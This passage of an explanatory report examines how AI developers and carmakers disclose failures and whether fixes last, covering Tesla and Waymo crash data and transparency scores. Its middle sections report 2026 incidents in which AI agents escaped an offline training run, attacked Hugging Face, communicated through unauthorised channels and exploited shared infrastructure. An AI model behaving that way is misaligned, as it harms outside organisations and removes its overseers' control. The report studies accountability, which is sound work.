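Companies very rarely wrote about specific incidents. Only 23 incidents (about 1%) led a company to revise a warning to mention the particular technology, product or harm. Companies themselves reported 33 incidents (1.7%). Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

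The share of incidents for which the company never disclosed the type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This may not mean that companies have become more open, because a general warning is easy to add and can be useful in a lawsuit. In earlier research on cybersecurity, companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn of cyberattacks regardless of their exposure.

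Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies' warnings matched their incidents more often than chance would predict, by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, the warnings would have covered 54% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, in advance. They actually covered 62%, so they were only modestly informative.

Securities filings are also limited evidence of secrecy. They exist to protect investors, so companies have no obvious reason to use them to report harms that cost the company nothing. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. An error that humiliates one of Google's users may be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. A missing warning therefore doesn't prove that a company hid something or broke the law.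 Companies can also warn investors about a problem without fixing it.

The study's largest gap is private companies, which don't file the reports it relies on. It therefore leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, even though OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should bring it into any later version of the study.

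### Who revealed the 2026 agent incidents?

The incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems are a better test of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the incidents were serious and other organisations could notice them.

| Event in 2026 | First public account | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
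| Gemini enters three companies' systems, May | A newspaper, then Google in September | About four months |
| Meta's Muse enters a company's systems | Meta, August | Unclear |
| An OpenAI agent gets out of an offline training run, 2 or 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Between 5 days and about three weeks |

OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It says it told the public the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. On 26 August it published a full technical report, after checking its findings with outside advisers. The accompanying post described how its models had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached third-party systems. That is a lot of detail for a company to volunteer, though Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then.

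The delay for OpenAI's September breach is uncertain because NDTV dates the breach to the 2nd and the Press Trust of India to the 20th. The table measures every delay from the event. The fairest measure of secrecy would start on the day the company found out, but outsiders rarely know that date. Anthropic may have taken months to publish because it did not notice the problem sooner. It also published nine days after OpenAI's admission, when every laboratory could expect questions about its own agents, so its post is only weak evidence that it would have come forward without that pressure.

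OpenAI had treated an earlier incident, in which its agents edited a wiki, differently. In a post on X reported by SiliconANGLE, it said it had historically seen misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) largely as a research question to cover in publications such as system cards. It said this changed in 2026 because misalignment had begun to have new kinds of real-world effects. The explanation is believable, since a company with no security category for such an event may have nobody whose job is to report it. Treating misalignment as a research question was also convenient for OpenAI, because a developer publishes system cards on its own timetable and the people affected may never read them.

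OpenAI was also late in telling Australia about agent activity involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI then began notifying affected organisations on a much larger scale. It had notified more than 100 by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for other cases, and that the Hugging Face case remained the most severe it had found. OpenAI conceded that in some cases its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

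This review is good evidence of care, because a company that wanted to know less could have searched less. It is weaker evidence of openness, because the notified organisations learn what happened while the public gets only a total. It is also hard to keep an incident quiet once 100 organisations know about it. If each independently had just a 1% chance of going public, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

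If California's untested allegation about undisclosed incidents is right, OpenAI was investigating more thoroughly and still keeping most of the cases from the public.

### What the Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers some evidence of whether developers are becoming more secretive over the years, which single incidents can't show. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models, including how they built them and how people use them.

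The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The three editions aren't strictly comparable, so these scores don't by themselves show that developers became much more open in a few months and then lost most of the gain. The 2025 edition explains that the researchers updated the indicators that year, made several harder to satisfy, and scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time.

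The four new companies can't account for the fall in the average score to 41, because they would have needed to average less than three points if the other nine had averaged 58. Either the stricter indicators lowered the scores or companies disclosed less, and probably both happened. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 in a year. But AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so companies could still score well under the stricter indicators.

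A company's transparency score also depends heavily on how much effort it puts into reporting. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher. A score may therefore fall because a company stopped preparing these reports, though stopping also makes the company less open.

There is little sign that public failures drive companies' transparency scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have had very different failures, yet all five ended up in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. That would give them a reason to disclose enough to avoid criticism but little reason to disclose more, since an excellent score brings few customers.

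### Tesla's blacked-out crash reports

Tesla is the clearest case of a company reporting failures to the government while hiding the details from the public. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the total. This partly reflects how much its customers use driver assistance, so it doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated on 15 October 2026, finds that Tesla has blacked out the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none.

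When *The Washington Post* sued for the data, Tesla argued that releasing it would let rivals count crashes for each version of its software and judge how fast it was improving, according to Electrek's *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’*. The newspaper's lawyers replied that drivers can already see which version they have.

In April 2026, a federal judge largely accepted Tesla's argument, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge ruled that the software versions and crash descriptions were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, but was not persuaded that the same applied to data on the conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

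Tesla has a real commercial reason for the redactions, since comparing crashes by software version would help a rival. But the same comparison would show the public whether an update had made the cars safer. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions might cover more than business secrets, according to Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS Crash Reports All Contain Same 47 Words*.

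Tesla then became more open about one product. In May 2026, it removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash reports, where it had been the only operator to black out every description. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concludes that most were not the system's fault. Its own list is less flattering:

- In seven crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving.
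- In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a fence, a pole or a parked truck. A remote human operator was driving in two of these.
- The other two involved a dog and a car that reversed into the Tesla.

Tesla withheld a fairly ordinary record for most of a year, so secrecy isn't proof that a company has something terrible to hide. But its reports did contain a useful warning, because two remote operators, who are supposed to help when the software gets stuck, crashed the car.

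Tesla was still publishing descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in September, when one of the cars hit a pothole in Dallas, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Its reasons for starting are unclear. The April ruling can't have forced the change, since Tesla had won on crash descriptions. But every other robotaxi operator published them, so Tesla's blank reports stood out, and Tesla was trying to persuade cities and regulators to accept its service. It had less to gain from publishing the descriptions in thousands of driver-assistance reports, some of which concern deaths.

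### Are there good reasons for silence?

Security is a strong reason to delay publication. An account of how an agent escaped could help another agent or a human attacker do the same before engineers fix the weakness. Software security researchers deal with this by telling the maker privately and publishing after a deadline, often 90 days. A similar deadline for AI incidents would give the developer time to fix the weakness without letting it keep the failure secret for good.

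Fear of litigation encourages secrecy and is hard to resolve, because a candid postmortem can become evidence for people suing the developer. The risk is greatest after the most harmful failures, which are also the ones others most need to learn from. US transport law offers a partial model. People suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence, but they can still sue and use other evidence, so the company can still be held liable.

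Privacy can also justify withholding some details. In letters asking NHTSA to keep its submissions confidential, Tesla pointed out that the submissions contained full vehicle identification numbers and video from inside and around cars, which could identify people. But it asked for secrecy "in perpetuity" for everything it had marked as confidential business information. Other carmakers' public reports show that it could have removed the numbers and video and left a description of the crash. Protecting privacy is harder with chatbots, because a conversation with someone in a mental health crisis may identify that person even without a name. Developers can still publish how many such conversations went wrong and how.

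These arguments mostly support leaving out details or waiting, and much less often support saying nothing.

### Making it safer to report

Aviation has made it less risky to admit a mistake. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

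There are far fewer frontier AI developers than pilots, so removing a company's name from an incident report might not hide its identity. Anyone reading about 700 agents attacking a platform for sharing models would know which company it was. Confidential reporting would work better for near misses that nobody outside the company has noticed. If the research on rocket launches is right, companies learn least from those near misses.

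It also matters whether employees feel safe to speak. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared medication errors across eight hospital units. Contrary to her expectation, the units with better leadership recorded more errors, probably because nurses there were less afraid to report them. A researcher who interviewed the staff without knowing the error figures also found those units more open. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high count of reported failures as a sign of carelessness. OpenAI's 100 notices may reflect how hard it looked more than how its agents compare with those of a laboratory that has reported nothing.

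The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* notes that OpenAI teams saw misaligned agent activity in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and failed to raise the alarm. They may not have understood what they saw, or may have thought that reporting it was someone else's job, so their silence doesn't show that they wanted to conceal it. But even honest executives can't disclose a problem that their staff haven't reported to them.

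### Laws that require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they report dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so.

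With the earlier figures, a penalty of 60 for concealment would raise the company's loss from being found out from 40 to 100, so it would do better to stay silent only if the chance of discovery were below 10%. A real fine of $1 million is unlikely to have that effect on a company that may have spent several times as much on computing to investigate one attack. The harm to its reputation from breaking the law could cost it much more than the fine.

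The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of it concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face attack, so lawyers could argue about whether it counts. There is little public evidence of how developers have used the reporting system, because their reports are exempt from public records requests and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

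The EU's AI Act requires some AI providers to report serious incidents to regulators, but these duties don't include telling the public. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must report to national authorities, usually within 15 days, once the rules for those systems apply to them.

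Confidential reports can still make companies more careful, because an authority can ask questions and compare cases. Cruise's false report to NHTSA shows that a company's own account can't always be trusted, but it also gave prosecutors grounds to charge the company. Even a heavily redacted report can expose a failure. Electrek has matched Tesla's reports with nine fatal crashes that police or local news had described as ordinary accidents. The reports gave the time, place and speed of each crash, and showed that driver assistance had been on. That doesn't prove that the system caused the crashes, but without the federal order requiring the reports, people outside Tesla might not have known to ask whether it did.

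### How care and secrecy rise together

Suppose a serious failure has a 10% chance of happening in a given year and a 50% chance of becoming public if it happens. If it costs the developer 40, but only when it becomes public, the expected cost is 2. Better testing that halves the chance of failure would save the developer 1, as would secrecy that halves the chance of discovery. Doing both would reduce the expected cost to 0.5. A developer that has just learned how much exposure costs therefore has a reason to pay for both, if they are cheap enough.

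OpenAI may have become both more careful and more secretive after the flattery episode. It improved its tests and later stopped publishing a sycophancy score for its everyday models. Tesla could likewise improve its driver-assistance software with every update while keeping the crash descriptions blacked out.

But secrecy also makes care less profitable. Once the developer has halved the chance of discovery, better testing saves it only 0.5 instead of 1, even though it prevents just as many failures. A testing programme that costs 0.7 a year would be worth paying for if the developer didn't hide its failures, but not if it did. Rules that make failures harder to hide can therefore lead a company to prevent more of them, even if the rules don't cover testing.

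## How can outsiders tell whether a fix has lasted?

Even companies that disclose their failures rarely report a year later whether the fix worked. Outsiders can repeat the test that exposed the fault, count later failures, track how the fix performs in everyday use, or compare the company's promises with its conduct, but each of these methods can mislead.

### Repeating the test

The most direct check is to repeat the original test. This can be as simple as searching Google Photos for gorillas, as journalists did in 2018 and 2023, but it takes more work when the fault is a high error rate.

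In May 2017, researchers tested three commercial products that classify a person in a photograph as male or female. They used portraits of members of parliament, roughly balanced by sex and skin tone. According to MIT News, the error rate for light-skinned men was at most 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it exceeded 20% in one product and 34% in the other two. The researchers sent their findings to the three makers in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later.

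Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added products from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had not named.

| Product | Errors for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over 20% | About 1.5% |
| Face++ | Over 34% | About 4% |
| IBM | Over 34% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
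| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had improved, while the two that hadn't been named, Amazon and Kairos, still made many mistakes, which suggests that publicity helped. But nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, so they may have improved too. IBM's new error rate was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

The retest also came too early to show that the fixes lasted, because Microsoft and Face++ had released their new versions only about eight weeks before. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, but on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. IBM left the face-recognition market in June 2020 and shut its product down, so outsiders can no longer test its fix. It is unclear whether anyone has since run the same portraits through the Microsoft and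 Face++ products.

### How a company can do well on a known test

A company can tune a product to a test, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose its engineers know the test consists of well-lit portraits of politicians and add thousands of similar pictures to the training data. Errors on the test might fall from 35% to 4%, while errors on badly lit phone snapshots fall only to 25%. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged this possibility. Nobody had given the companies the portraits, but they could have rebuilt the set from the first audit's paper.

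Testers can make it harder for developers to tune a product to the test by keeping some questions secret and writing new ones for each round. If a product does much better on the old public questions than on equally hard new ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the old ones.

A retest's result depends on how the answers are scored as well as on the questions. IBM ran its own version of the portrait test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. It had counted only the answers its product gave with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever answer the product rated more likely, though they left out pictures in which it found no face. Under either rule, a product can look accurate because hard pictures are left out, so a fair retest should also report how many were left out.

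### When nothing goes wrong

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to reproduce, so outsiders have to wait and count how many occur. If none occur, they can use a simple rule to work out how much they have learned.

Suppose failures happen at random, at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when r × n equals 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, a rate above 3/n is unlikely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

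The rule works well for chatbots because testers can run many conversations quickly. After 30,000 test conversations without a particular failure, its rate in such conversations is probably below one in 10,000. Evidence about cars accumulates much more slowly. Cruise estimated that, before its software update, a collision like the one in October 2023 could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show that the new software did better, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision.

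Cruise's cars had driven roughly five million miles without a human driver by the time of the crash. Another five million miles without a similar collision would have shown only that such collisions probably happened less than once every 1.7 million miles, a far weaker claim than Cruise had already made for its old software.

The crash also casts some doubt on Cruise's estimate. If such collisions happened once in 10 million miles on average, the chance of at least one in the first five million was 39%, compared with 5% if they happened once in 100 million miles. The crash therefore fits the higher rate in Cruise's range better, although many other kinds of freak accident were possible, and whichever happened first would have looked just as unlikely.

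A count also depends on someone noticing the failures. If half of them go unreported, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Each software update may change the failure rate too. A company that updates its cars every few weeks may never drive 30 million miles on one version, so it also needs evidence from simulations and test tracks, where it can create the dangerous situation on purpose.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

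Regulators sometimes monitor how a fix performs in everyday use. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. By then, a federal investigation had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, according to Auto Dealer Today. Tesla conceded in its recall filing, which NHTSA quotes, that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla also said it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

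According to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had received the update by the end of 2025. That is excellent evidence that Tesla put the change into use, but the report doesn't cover whether drivers paid more attention afterwards.

In April 2024, within months of Tesla's Autopilot recall, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. NHTSA also tested the cars with the camera obscured and found no difference between when driver warnings began before the update and when they began after it.

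The test is more worrying than the crash count. Twenty crashes among two million cars could mean that safety improved or got worse, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on and how often comparable crashes happened before. The 13 earlier crashes can't serve as a baseline because they include only fatal ones and come from a longer period.

NHTSA asked Tesla for better evidence, giving it until 1 July 2024 to supply comparative data on updated cars, including crashes and warnings to drivers to put their hands on the wheel, according to The Washington Times (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since. Outsiders can't easily make the comparison themselves, because Tesla keeps the software versions in its crash reports confidential.

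### Waymo and the school buses

Outsiders have much better information about Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, because cameras on the city's school buses record vehicles that pass them illegally, so the school district can count violations without relying on Waymo.

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars sometimes stopped for these buses and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, which sometimes led the system to treat a stopped Waymo as blocking the bus. Koopman had suspected a similar cause at Cruise, where a rule meant to keep cars from blocking traffic may have contributed to the dragging.

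Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, but the district had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven had either a different cause or no cause that Waymo had identified.

The 19 violations took place between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That is about 1.5 a week. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Five more in about eight weeks is 0.6 a week, but school closures and chance could explain this large drop. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced only about eight violations in the rest, with an almost one in five chance of seeing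 five or fewer.

Waymo's chief safety officer replied that there had been no collisions and that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he pointed out that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need to count how often each encountered a stopped school bus. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

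One of the later violations had a different cause from the fault Waymo had described. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the stopped bus, as did five other vehicles. The November software change may have worked as intended that morning, but the children were exposed to the same danger.

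### Did Waymo's correction fail?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. It had found that "a majority" of the incidents it identified took place after the date of the fix, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 21 in the 12 months after, most would have come after it even though the monthly rate had fallen by about three-quarters.

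The actual numbers would settle this point, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency's filing marks the total confidential.

Waymo replied, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had received no citations since March 2026. If Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between then and early November, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound for Austin at 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. That would be impressive, but it assumes that Waymo's claim is complete, that the cameras and the citation process kept working, and that its cars still met as many school buses. NHTSA may also be counting incidents that never led to a citation.

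On this evidence, the November update did not solve the problem alone, but something Waymo did by the following spring may have solved it. An outsider who checked in January would have found the fix failing, but might have found a working one in November.

### Checking what companies promised

Researchers can also check directly whether companies have kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 16 companies that had signed eight commitments on subjects such as red teaming, security and public reporting. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company one point for each indicator that its own published documents show it has met.

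The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months.

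A high score can also mislead, because the researchers looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023. A practice that began that year and lapsed in 2024 could still earn a point. The score is therefore better evidence that companies acted on their commitments than that they kept doing so. The evidence also ended in December 2024, three months before Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report. To measure persistence, someone would have to score the same companies again and require recent evidence for every point.

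Companies can also change the promise itself. Wang and colleagues found that they often withdraw documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. Outsiders can save dated copies of a policy, or use those in the Internet Archive, and compare them word by word. This reveals unannounced edits, such as a "must" changed to a "may". Someone has to read each edit, though, because many are harmless clarifications. Comparing texts also can't reveal that staff have stopped performing a check if the policy stays online unchanged.

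### Why hosted models are hard to test again

Most of the best-known AI models run on the developer's computers, and outsiders can only send them questions. The developer can replace a model at any time, or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Researchers who return after a year may find that the model is gone or that a different one has the same name.

The product that people use may also differ from the model that researchers test. Researchers who tested GPT-4o through the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt, could have missed the effect of OpenAI's April 2025 edit to that prompt. For a retest to be useful, researchers therefore need to record the exact version, the date, the settings and whether they used the app.

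A score may also change because the test has changed. Suppose an old model gives acceptable answers to 90% of the questions in a 2025 test, and its successor does so for 84% in a 2026 test. If the old model would have scored only 80% in the 2026 test, then that test is harder and the successor is better, despite its lower score. To find out, testers need to run both models on the same test, which they can't do once the developer has withdrawn the old one.

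Testers can partly solve this by reusing some old questions in each new test, although developers may by then have tuned their models to those questions. Testers can also save the old model's answers. If they use another AI model as the grader and its developer updates it, they can rescore the saved answers with the updated grader to distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the model being tested. Developers could make this much easier by giving outside testers access to retired versions of their models for a year or two.

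Open-weight models avoid part of the problem because anyone can download and keep a copy. But the copy won't show what safeguards a company added in its own product.

### The minimum record

A company could make its fixes much easier to check by publishing five things about each one:

- The dated promise, in words that an outsider could show to be false.
- The owner, meaning the person or post responsible for keeping the change in use. Naming a post helps when people leave.
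- The test, including its scoring rule and the version of the product.
- The date of the retest, set in advance so that the company can't wait for a flattering moment.
- The result, published whether or not it is good.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy and gave it a score, but did not publish a date for the next test. The public record of Waymo's school-bus fix is one of the more complete, but it still has gaps.

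| Item | Waymo's school-bus fix |
|---|---|
| Promise | By 17 November 2025, an update to all affected cars so that they would not drive on while a school bus's signals were active |
| Owner | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the update, but it is unclear who is responsible for checking it now |
| Test | Violations recorded by cameras on Austin's buses, without the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus |
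| Retest date | None announced by Waymo |
| Result | About 1.5 violations a week before the fix and 0.6 in the first two months after it, then no citations since March 2026 by Waymo's account |

Waymo could fill the largest gap by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encounter each month. The company already says its cars safely handle thousands of these encounters a week nationwide, so it presumably has the figure.
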